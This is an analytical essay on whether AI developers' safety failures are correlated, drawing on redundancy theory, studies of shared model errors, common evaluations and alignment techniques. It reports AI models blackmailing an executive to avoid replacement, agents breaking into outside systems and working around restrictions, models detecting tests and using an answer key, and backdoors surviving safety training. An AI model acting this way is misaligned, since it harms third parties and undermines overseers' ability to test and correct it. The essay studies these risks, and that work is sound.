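Software engineers had this argument forty years ago, when some proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program for some critical systems, such as aircraft controls. The system would then take a vote among their outputs. This works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether an incoming object is a threat. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests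 to be accepted, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. The common faults that Knight and Leveson found involved students from both universities, so a bad habit at one university couldn't explain the shared failures. When checking whether three points lay in a straight line, for example, more than one student remembered only one of the two angles at which they do. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes.

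Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out the mathematics. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on it. Pick two programmers at random who never influence each other. On input x, both of their programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

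P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average chance that a single program fails, so p² would be the chance that both fail if their failures were independent overall. The variance is the added chance that both fail because inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails with probability ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6², or 26%, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The coins are correlated because the same condition applies to both, even though neither affects the other.

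The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few hard cases. Take the five developers with a 1% annual risk each. Suppose that in 49 years out of 50 nothing happens that could make any of them fail, and that in the remaining year a situation arises in which each has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. Like a recession in Vasicek's model of borrowers, this situation raises everyone's risk at once. Each developer's annual risk is still 1%, but the chance that two or more fail rises from 0.098% with fully independent failures to 1.6%, and the chance that all five fail rises from one in ten billion to about one in 1,600. The chance of at least one failure drops from 4.9% to 1.9%.

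Voting also helps less than it would if programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average on two in 10,000 inputs, with some inputs harder than others in a pattern they thought realistic. If failures were independent, five programs voting together would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs, but with uneven difficulty it takes seventeen. On any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely.

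### Programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 radar problem to five AI coding tools instead of students. The tools used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 entry tests. In the next million tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

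Most of the faulty programs had trouble with two similar conditions in the problem. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least one test. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed exactly the same tests. The mistake was avoidable, since none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed any test.

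Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times for groups of three. The worst single program failed more than 10,000 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. A vote removes a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two of them share, and nearly all the remaining mistakes were shared.

Mixing models helped less in a broader experiment by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems and discarded the programs that failed basic checks. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote among five was correct 91% of the time, which is less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came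 from one model, the vote achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. Asking the same model to be unconventional made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a program had to handle, than on ordinary ones. This matters for safety because the worst accidents probably happen in unusual conditions.

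Unlike Kim and Goel, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, while weaker ones tended to make the same mistakes. But the studies measure different things. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and a good model that errs may pick the most plausible one, whereas a program can go wrong in thousands of ways. It is too early to conclude that different developers' models will inevitably fail in more similar ways as they improve.

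### What remains after adjusting for difficulty

If hard questions explain the overlap, it should disappear once researchers account for difficulty. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. They applied a method from educational testing that assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, then uses these to estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. They then checked whether pairs of models still failed together more often than the estimates implied. Most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

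This is strong evidence that difficulty matters, but the adjustment can also remove too much of the correlation. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for an AI model, so Jo and colleagues had to infer it from how many models got the question wrong. If every model in the sample shares a blind spot, the method treats the affected questions as hard and the correlation disappears.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 random forests, a type of prediction model, trained on the same data. When they analysed these alone, the models seemed to fail almost independently. When they added other types of model, they found that some questions were hard mainly for random forests, and the correlation appeared. The same happened when they started with only OpenAI's models and added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of question difficulty can explain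 away any pattern of joint failure.

Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models on Helm are independent or too alike for the method to detect any dependence. They reached a firmer answer for Hugging Face's more varied collection, where the models fell into two clusters. These clusters matched who had built the models, or what the models were built from, better than they matched any difference between subjects such as mathematics and reading. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the overlap comes from the models' common origins.

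*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reached a similar result in a larger comparison, using 395 models and almost 28,000 questions. It appeared on the website Future Shock under the names of Zinner and "Beacon Bot", presumably a piece of software. The median similarity between models on the CAPA measure was 0.498, about the same as in the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time. After an adjustment for question difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018, practically zero. These are different measures, so one can't subtract them to find the share that difficulty explains. Only about 4% of the possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions for a comparison, and outsiders can't rerun the full analysis from the published data.

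Zinner also gave 1,500 new questions to ten models, which avoided the problem of patchy records. This time a small positive link between models from different families remained after the adjustment. The groups of models that failed together didn't match the companies that made them, so the number of developers is a poor measure of the number of independent systems. In another test, Zinner gave the models severely conflicting instructions, and joint failures became more than four times as common. Models that look nearly independent on ordinary questions can therefore still fail together when they all face unusual conditions.

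Difficulty also doesn't easily explain why models err in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The models tended to miss on the same side, whereas difficulty alone should make some guess too high and others too low. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83, or between 0.6 and 0.7 with less weight on the most extreme answers. Averaging the 15 models' answers would have cut their bias almost fourfold if their biases were unrelated, but it didn't cut it at all. Errors weren't noticeably more alike within a model family than across families, which suggests a cause common to nearly all the models, such as the human writing they learned from.

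Question difficulty probably accounts for most of the overlap in models' errors on quizzes. Common origins probably account for a smaller part, but nobody has established how much. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues is a partial exception, since it found that difficulty explains little of the rise in similarity as models improve. That finding concerns the trend, so difficulty could still explain most of the overlap at any one level of ability.

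### Does the reason matter?

When several developers' safeguards fail together, the public is harmed just as much if the cause is a hard-to-stop attack as if it is something the developers share. If a new kind of attack is so hard to stop that it gets past the safeguards of all five developers, the public faces five unprotected models at once, even if the developers have nothing in common. A regulator who wants to know how often several developers will fail together should therefore use the correlation between their failures before any adjustment for how hard the attacks are to stop.

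The adjustment helps in deciding what to do about models failing together. If they fail together because the developers all use one flawed dataset, some developers can switch to another. If they fail together because the task is hard, switching datasets, architectures or suppliers won't help much, and neither will adding a sixth developer as a backup. The remedy is then to make the task easier, for example by limiting what models may do without human approval, or to keep models away from the task until they improve.

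There is no sharp line between a question being hard and models sharing a flaw. A question may be hard for today's models only because of how developers train them all. Multiplying large numbers, for example, is hard for most people but easy for a pocket calculator. If developers trained their models differently, some of what now looks like difficulty might turn out to have been a common flaw.

### From quiz answers to dangerous behaviour

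Shared mistakes on exam questions are weak evidence that models would also fail together in a catastrophe. Models get a large share of these questions wrong, while the failures that safety thresholds are meant to prevent should be very rare. Lenders learned that the correlation between ordinary failures is a poor guide to the most extreme ones. Most of the exams also test knowledge, whereas a catastrophe may depend on whether a model pursues an aim nobody intended, or whether a separate filter blocks a dangerous request, and two models that make identical mistakes in history could have quite different safeguards.

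In all these experiments, researchers also give every model the same question, whereas in ordinary use one developer's model may meet a situation that exposes a flaw years before another's does. Two models with the same flaw will fail in the same period only if both meet such a situation in that period. This is likely with misuse, because an attacker who finds a trick that works on one model can try it on the others within minutes. With accidents, the likelihood depends on how similar the models' tasks are.

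What the quizzes do establish is that buying from different companies doesn't guarantee independence.

Tests of behaviour bear more directly on the dangers that matter. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, handle email on their own at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%.

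In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, this is an input with a difficulty of around 0.8 or more for these models. If a similar situation arose at many companies in the same month, most of the models would fail, whichever developer had made them. But the scenario was artificial. Anthropic designed it to leave the models few other ways to reach their goals, and knew of no such case in real use. The test also doesn't show whether the models learned the behaviour from common data, from similar training or from one another. Some models in the wider study behaved much better than these five.

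In 2026, two developers disclosed failures outside such staged settings. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most of those cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

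At both companies, agents went past a limit while carrying out a task. One possible reason is that both developers train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks, which could teach a model to treat restrictions as obstacles. The disclosures don't establish whether this is the cause, and two companies are too few to calculate a correlation. But they do show similar failures at two leading developers within a few months. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents went wrong together and could learn from one another, which shows how strongly failures can cluster inside one company. A limit that counts failures by developer would count all of these as a single failure.

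## What happens when developers rely on the same tests and safety techniques?

If two developers trust the same faulty test, each can honestly report that its dangerous model is below the threshold, even if the models have no flaw in common. A safety technique that several developers use can also stop working for all of them at once.

### Which tests and evaluators recur

A leading developer usually releases a model with a system card, a report on what the model can do and how the developer tested its safety. The 2026 cards from OpenAI and Anthropic overlap a good deal.

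OpenAI and Anthropic both use virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit, to test whether a model could help someone make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 322 of these questions, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Google used a version of that test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

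Both companies also have a higher threshold, for help with new kinds of weapon. In one of the tests for it, the model must predict how changes to the shell of a virus used in gene therapy affect how well the virus packages its genes. OpenAI gave this test to Astra, and Anthropic lists it for Claude Sonnet 5. Neither company relies on it alone, since OpenAI has three more tests at this level and Anthropic has one on RNA sequences. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the higher threshold, and Anthropic concluded the same about Claude Fable 5.1, with some uncertainty, so a test that misses something would do the most harm at this level.

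Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on two cybersecurity benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI built one of its tests of Astra's behaviour from ExploitGym tasks.

The outside evaluators and their tools also overlap. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 5 and Astra. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, has tested models from both companies. METR tested Claude Fable 5.1 and investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The UK institute tested Astra partly with its own version of Petri, an auditing program that Anthropic developed.

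Developers have good reasons to share tests and evaluators. Few organisations have the expertise to test these models, and common tests make models easier to compare. An evaluator that sees several companies' models can also pass on a warning from one company to the others. The UK institute designed a new test for Astra after AI models had attacked real open-source software projects.

Developers that share a test can still make different errors, because they use different versions and score them differently. On one multiple-choice test about biological threats, Astra got 63% of the questions right, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. To be cautious, OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%. A developer that didn't count them as correct would have placed the same model below the warning level.

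Developers could also all miss a danger because none of them looks for it. METR compared twelve frameworks in March 2025 and found that they most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Fewer covered models that deceive their developers about their aims.

An evaluator can even cause an accident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the real systems of outside organisations. The test systems had been left connected to the internet, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helps it run tests. The incidents involved three different models, so one mistake undermined the containment of all three. An evaluator that made the same mistake with several clients could cause similar incidents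 at all of them.

### Models that recognise a test

The most worrying flaw that tests could share is that models can tell when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still be dangerous in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

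Models from several companies have this ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 conversations and coding sessions, of which 413 came from tests. The score is roughly how often a model would pick out the test if it saw one example of each, so guessing would give 50%. The weakest models scored 76% and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 89%. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Developers use many of these tests in their system cards.

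The models may also rely on similar clues. In a smaller experiment with six models from those three companies, all six judged that sessions produced by Claude Opus 4.5 looked most like real use. But on one set of workplace tasks, GPT-5.4 more often focused on the realistic task, while the Claude and Gemini models gave more weight to explicit signs of a test.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, and a model that recognises one may still behave as usual. But *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from two developers in which recognition did change behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. In a more direct experiment, OpenAI and Apollo found that a model misbehaved in secret more often when they suppressed its reasoning about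 whether it was in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. OpenAI accepts that awareness of testing has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how this can affect a threshold. In it, a developer wants a model to scheme in at most 10% of cases and measures a rate of 5% in tests. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use, the true rate is 25%. The model passes the developer's tests but schemes two and a half times as often as the threshold allows.

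Running the same test more times wouldn't help. A model that always follows the rules in tests and never does outside them would score 50% when averaged over an equal number of test-like and realistic situations. So would a model that follows the rules half the time everywhere. To tell the two models apart, a developer has to compare how each behaves in the two kinds of situation.

Apollo has run into this problem at both companies. It concluded that its tests of Claude 4.6 couldn't provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Apollo later tested a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra before the model's release in September 2026. On one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its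 reasoning that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could think. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, decided that such low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

Counting how often a model mentions testing doesn't settle how often it recognizes a test. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned testing in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the newer model might be less aware of tests, or its awareness might be harder to see.

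Dismissing all these tests would go too far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models that mention being in a test behave much as they otherwise would. OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. When it left out every case in which either model mentioned testing, Astra still made about 57% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol.

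Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. In the UK institute's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet. It often considered that the targets might be fake. If it attacked them only because it suspected they were fake, the test would have overstated the danger.

Nobody knows how much models' awareness of being tested distorts the results, and the direction of the distortion isn't always known either. This doubt applies to several leading developers at once, because their models can all recognize tests.

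### A 10% chance that the test is wrong

The five developers from the earlier examples can show what this kind of doubt does to the total. Suppose they all use one test to decide whether their models are safe enough to release. There is a 90% chance that the test is sound, in which case each developer's true risk of a failure this year is 0.1%. There is a 10% chance that it misses something important, in which case each developer's risk is 9.1%. The numbers are made up, but they give each developer the familiar average of 1%:

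0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%

All five models pass the test whether it is sound or flawed. Every developer is well within a 1% limit if the test is sound, but unknowingly at nine times that limit if it is flawed.

Assume that the failures are independent once we know whether the test is sound. With a sound test, the chance of two or more failures is only about 0.001%. With a flawed one, it is:

1 − 0.909⁵ − 5 × 0.091 × 0.909⁴ ≈ 6.9%

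Since the test has a 10% chance of being flawed, the overall chance of two or more failures is about 0.69%, seven times the 0.098% for five developers with independent 1% risks. The chance that all five fail rises from one in ten billion to about one in 1.6 million. The chance of at least one failure falls a little, from 4.9% to 4.2%, because most failures occur together in the cases where the test is flawed.

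If one developer fails, the probability that the test is flawed rises from 10% to 91%, because the flawed case accounts for 0.91 percentage points of that developer's 1% risk. The estimated risk at each of the other four developers then rises from 1% to about 8.3%. They should stop relying on the test immediately, even if their own models have caused no trouble.

A year without failures is much less informative. Even with a flawed test, there is a 62% chance that none of the five fails in a given year. After one such year, the probability that the test is flawed falls only from 10% to about 6.5%. Unlike a recession, which eventually ends, a flawed test stays flawed until someone fixes it.

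### What a second test would change

Now suppose the five developers add a second shared test, which also has a 10% chance of being flawed. If either test is sound, it reveals the danger and the developers fix it, which lowers each developer's risk to 0.1%. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both tests are flawed is only 1%. Each developer's average risk falls to 0.19%, and the chance of two or more failures falls almost tenfold, to 0.07%.

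But if models recognise the first test, they may well recognise the second. Suppose the second test has a 50% chance of being flawed whenever the first is. Then both are flawed 5% of the time, and adding the second test only halves the chance of two or more failures.

| | One shared test | Two tests, independent flaws | Two tests, often the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk for each developer | 1% | 0.19% | 0.55% |
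| At least one developer fails | 4.2% | 0.87% | 2.4% |
| Two or more fail | 0.69% | 0.07% | 0.34% |

A second organisation running a similar test therefore adds much less than a different kind of evidence would. OpenAI took a step towards such evidence by having Astra continue 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, using simulated tools. When OpenAI asked another model to tell the original session from Astra's simulated one, the model was wrong 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Still, Astra mentioned testing in about 10% of the replayed tasks, and ordinary office work rarely includes the extreme situations that matter most.

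Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) did this to make a model behave as it did with real users. This method wouldn't require a test that the model can't distinguish from real use. But it requires access to the model's internals, which developers often don't give to outside evaluators.

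### Seven safety techniques and seven ways to fail

Developers also use many of the same techniques to make models safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether different techniques would fail under the same conditions. They begin with defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can work when another fails. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail at once in one case out of ten billion. If they always failed together, the chance would be 10%, the same as with a single technique.

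Dung and Mai examine seven techniques. Three of them fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which is now standard practice.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does the rating, following principles that people have written down.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.

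The other four are further from everyday use, at least for making the most capable models safe. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems to solve, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.

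For each technique, Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might make it fail. They argued from the existing literature and did not run experiments or estimate probabilities. For example, they decided that extreme abilities could make RLHF fail because people can't reliably rate claims they can't check. They judged that collusion between AI systems threatens RLAIF, where the model in training and the model that rates it could cooperate, but not RLHF, where the ratings come directly from people.

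| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
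| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work isn't much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models apply their safety training dangerously in new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

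The entries for iterated amplification are unclear because Dung and Mai's table and text disagree about deception and collusion.

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation overlap the most, since they may fail under the same six conditions. RLHF shares five of these. So the three techniques that are cheapest to adopt are also poor backups for one another. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Dung and Mai cite a study by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to misbehave when given a certain trigger. Three standard training methods, including RLHF, failed to remove this hidden tendency, even in combination.

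Debate and representation engineering complement each other best, because only the last condition clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, but caution that nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. Scientist AI has the fewest clear weaknesses, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Companies would therefore be reluctant to adopt it, though a publicly funded project might be willing to.

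Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it can't be used to measure how correlated the techniques' failures are. It counts each condition equally, however likely it is. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception, but one might fail nine times out of ten and the other only rarely. The overlap also depends on how they divide the conditions. If they split "AI systems collude" into several kinds of collusion, two techniques that now look alike might turn out to have different weaknesses. Dung and Mai also leave out testing, monitoring and government controls, which might still work when training fails.

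### From one developer's layers to five developers

Dung and Mai write about layers of protection around one AI system, where overlap between the layers raises the developer's own risk. Their conclusion does not apply directly to an industry in which every developer uses RLHF, because when several developers use the same layers, each one's risk can stay the same while their failures become more likely to coincide.

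Suppose each of the five developers uses two techniques, and each technique has a 10% chance of failing this year. A developer's risk is 1% if its two techniques fail independently and 10% if they always fail together. If the developers fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them fails is 4.9% in the first case and 41% in the second.

Now suppose that each developer uses two techniques that fail independently of each other, but all five developers use the same two, and a technique that fails at one developer fails at all of them. Each developer's risk is still 1%, but any failure now affects all five, so the chance of at least one failure drops to 1%. Reducing the overlap between a developer's own techniques is useful whatever the harm. Whether developers should also use different techniques from one another depends on the harm.

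A technique won't necessarily fail at the same time for two developers either, because they use different raters, written principles and base models. If RLHF fails because models become extremely capable, the most advanced developer would probably run into trouble first, and the others might have a few months to learn from it. A model that fakes good behaviour might appear at one company and not at another. But if a certain kind of work is as hard to judge as it is to do, every developer who tries to train a model to do it faces the same problem.

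### Testing each other's models

Developers can depend less on any one test by running their tests on each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, each running some of its internal alignment tests on the other's already released models. They published the results that August.

Exchanging tests can reduce risk even though both companies then depend on the same tests. Suppose two companies each have their own test, and each test has a 10% chance of being flawed, with the same risks as before. Each company has a 1% risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 2%, and the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If they exchange tests and fix whatever either test finds, each company's risk falls to 0.19%, the chance that at least one fails falls to about 0.37%, and the chance that both fail falls slightly, to about 0.008%. The benefit comes from each company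 adding a test. If both companies had instead dropped one of the tests and relied on the other, the chance that both fail would have risen to about 0.08%.

A separate case is when one evaluator tests models from several developers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 through the same simulations of work as a research assistant at an AI company. They found no sabotage of safety research by any of the four. The results are easy to compare, and the evaluator has no product to sell. But if the simulations have a blind spot, it applies to all four models.

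The 2025 exchange also lacked much of what a regulator would want. It involved two companies, and each tested models that the public was already using, so it couldn't prevent a bad release. Competitors have good reason to look hard for each other's mistakes, but also to keep their best tests and newest models to themselves. If one company shares its tests, the other might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the tests would then reveal less. The benefit of exchanging tests also depends on the two tests having different flaws. If each company's models can recognise the other's tests, the result will be closer to the last column of the table than to the middle one.

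## Is it safer for developers to share safety methods or to differ?

A good safety method makes each developer that adopts it safer. But if all developers rely on the same method, a flaw in it can affect them all at once. Sharing is usually better when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. When a catastrophe would take several failures, sharing is better only if the shared method is much safer than the ones it replaces, or if developers back it up with something different.

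### What if a shared method halves the risk?

Suppose five developers each use their own safety method, with a 2% risk of failure a year, and their failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, and the chance of two or more is 0.38%. Then one developer finds a method that halves the risk, and all five adopt it. In the worst case for sharing, all five now fail together or not at all, so the chance of at least one failure falls to 1%, but the chance of two or more rises to 1%.

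| | Separate methods, 2% each | Shared method, 1% each, fully dependent | Shared method, 1% each, a third of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one developer fails | 9.6% | 1% | 3.6% |
| Two or more fail | 0.38% | 1% | 0.38% |
| All five fail | 1 in 300 million | 1% | 0.33% |

When a single failure is enough to cause the harm, sharing a safety method cuts the risk almost tenfold. If sharing meant that developers always failed together, a shared method that left each with a 9% risk would still be slightly safer overall than five separate methods at 2% each. This isn't a reason to adopt a worse method, because real failures won't overlap perfectly.

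For a harm that needs two failures, sharing raises the risk from 0.38% to 1%. For sharing to be safer here too, the shared method would have to bring each developer's risk below 0.38%, about a fifth of what it was. More generally, five developers make ten pairs, so if each has a small independent risk p, the chance of two or more failures is about 10p². A fully dependent shared method, which fails for every developer or for none, must therefore cut the risk by more than a factor of about 1/(10p). This factor is five when p is 2%, ten when p is 1%, and 100 when p is 0.1%, so sharing is easiest to justify while developers' own methods are poor.

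Full dependence is an extreme assumption, since a developer can also fail for reasons unrelated to the shared method. In the last column, only a third of each developer's remaining risk comes from the shared method. The chance of two or more failures is then the same as with separate methods, and the chance of at least one is much lower. If the shared method accounted for less than a third of the risk, both chances would be lower than with separate methods, but the chance that all five developers fail would still be far higher.

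### Why sharing is attractive

Amodei believes that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly because of job candidates. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

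Amodei admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. The size of the effect is hard to measure, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the answer. But safety methods can spread, as training on human ratings did after OpenAI described it.

Sharing can also make flaws easier to find and fix. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that if every firm hires with the same algorithm, discrimination may be easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes follow directly from that algorithm's ranking. If five AI developers use the same safety method, the other four can learn from a near miss at any one of them that they have the same flaw. If they use five different methods, the near miss may be informative only to the developer that had it. This advantage depends on developers reporting near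 misses, and on the flaw causing minor trouble before it causes a disaster.

Another danger of differing is that some developers will use worse methods. Suppose the best available method leaves a 1% risk of failure, and the next four leave 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If five developers each use a different method, four of them are less safe than if they had all shared the best one. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 14%, compared with 1% from sharing. The chance of two or more failures is 0.8%, only slightly below the 1% from sharing.

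### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

A shared method might fail, but sharing can also do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms can all have good reason to adopt the same, more accurate algorithm and still make worse decisions on average than they did without it.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, of whom two are strong and one is weak. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest name still available on its list. A firm can use its own manager's ranking, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The numbers here are made up:

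| Where the ranking puts the weak candidate | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own manager | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The shared algorithm | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The algorithm is more accurate than a manager. It is less likely to put the weak candidate first and more likely to put them last.

If both firms rely on their managers, the first firm hires the weak candidate 20% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's manager prefers the weak candidate to the remaining strong one 40% of the time. The weak candidate therefore gets a job with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. If both firms use the algorithm, the weak candidate gets a job whenever the algorithm ranks them first or second, which happens 55% of the time.

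Yet each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. If a firm's competitor uses a manager, switching to the algorithm cuts the firm's chance of hiring the weak candidate from 26% to 14.5%. If the competitor uses the algorithm, switching cuts it from 29% to 27.5%. So both firms switch and end up at 27.5% instead of 26%. When they share the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the next name on a list the first has already used, instead of getting a fresh opinion from its own manager.

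The loss from sharing is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the hired candidates are worth about 4% less in total than if both firms had used their own judgement. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some models of ranking errors, sharing does no harm. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later showed in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, under fairly general conditions, firms that choose selfishly achieve at least half the best possible total value even in the worst case, though half would be a large loss.

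Hedden and Raghavan add that the case for separate judgements usually assumes independent errors, which is implausible for both people and algorithms. They also simulated firms averaging their separate estimates and all using the result. Averaging worked best, separate estimates came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. AI developers could do the equivalent by combining all their safety tests instead of choosing one, though someone would still have to pay to build each test.

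The hiring result doesn't carry over directly to safety methods, because any number of developers can use the same safeguard, while two firms can't hire the same person. It applies better to the search for dangers. If five developers each have time to investigate only one suspected flaw, and all use the same tool to rank the suspected flaws, they may all miss a serious one that the tool ranks too low.

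A related problem with a single algorithm is that people stop trying alternatives and never learn whether one was better. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the strongest objection to using one. It could become more common as AI takes over safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in models. For most of them, the agents settled on one kind of solution partway through. That may be an efficient way to fix a known problem, but several developers using similar agents may well settle on the same solution.

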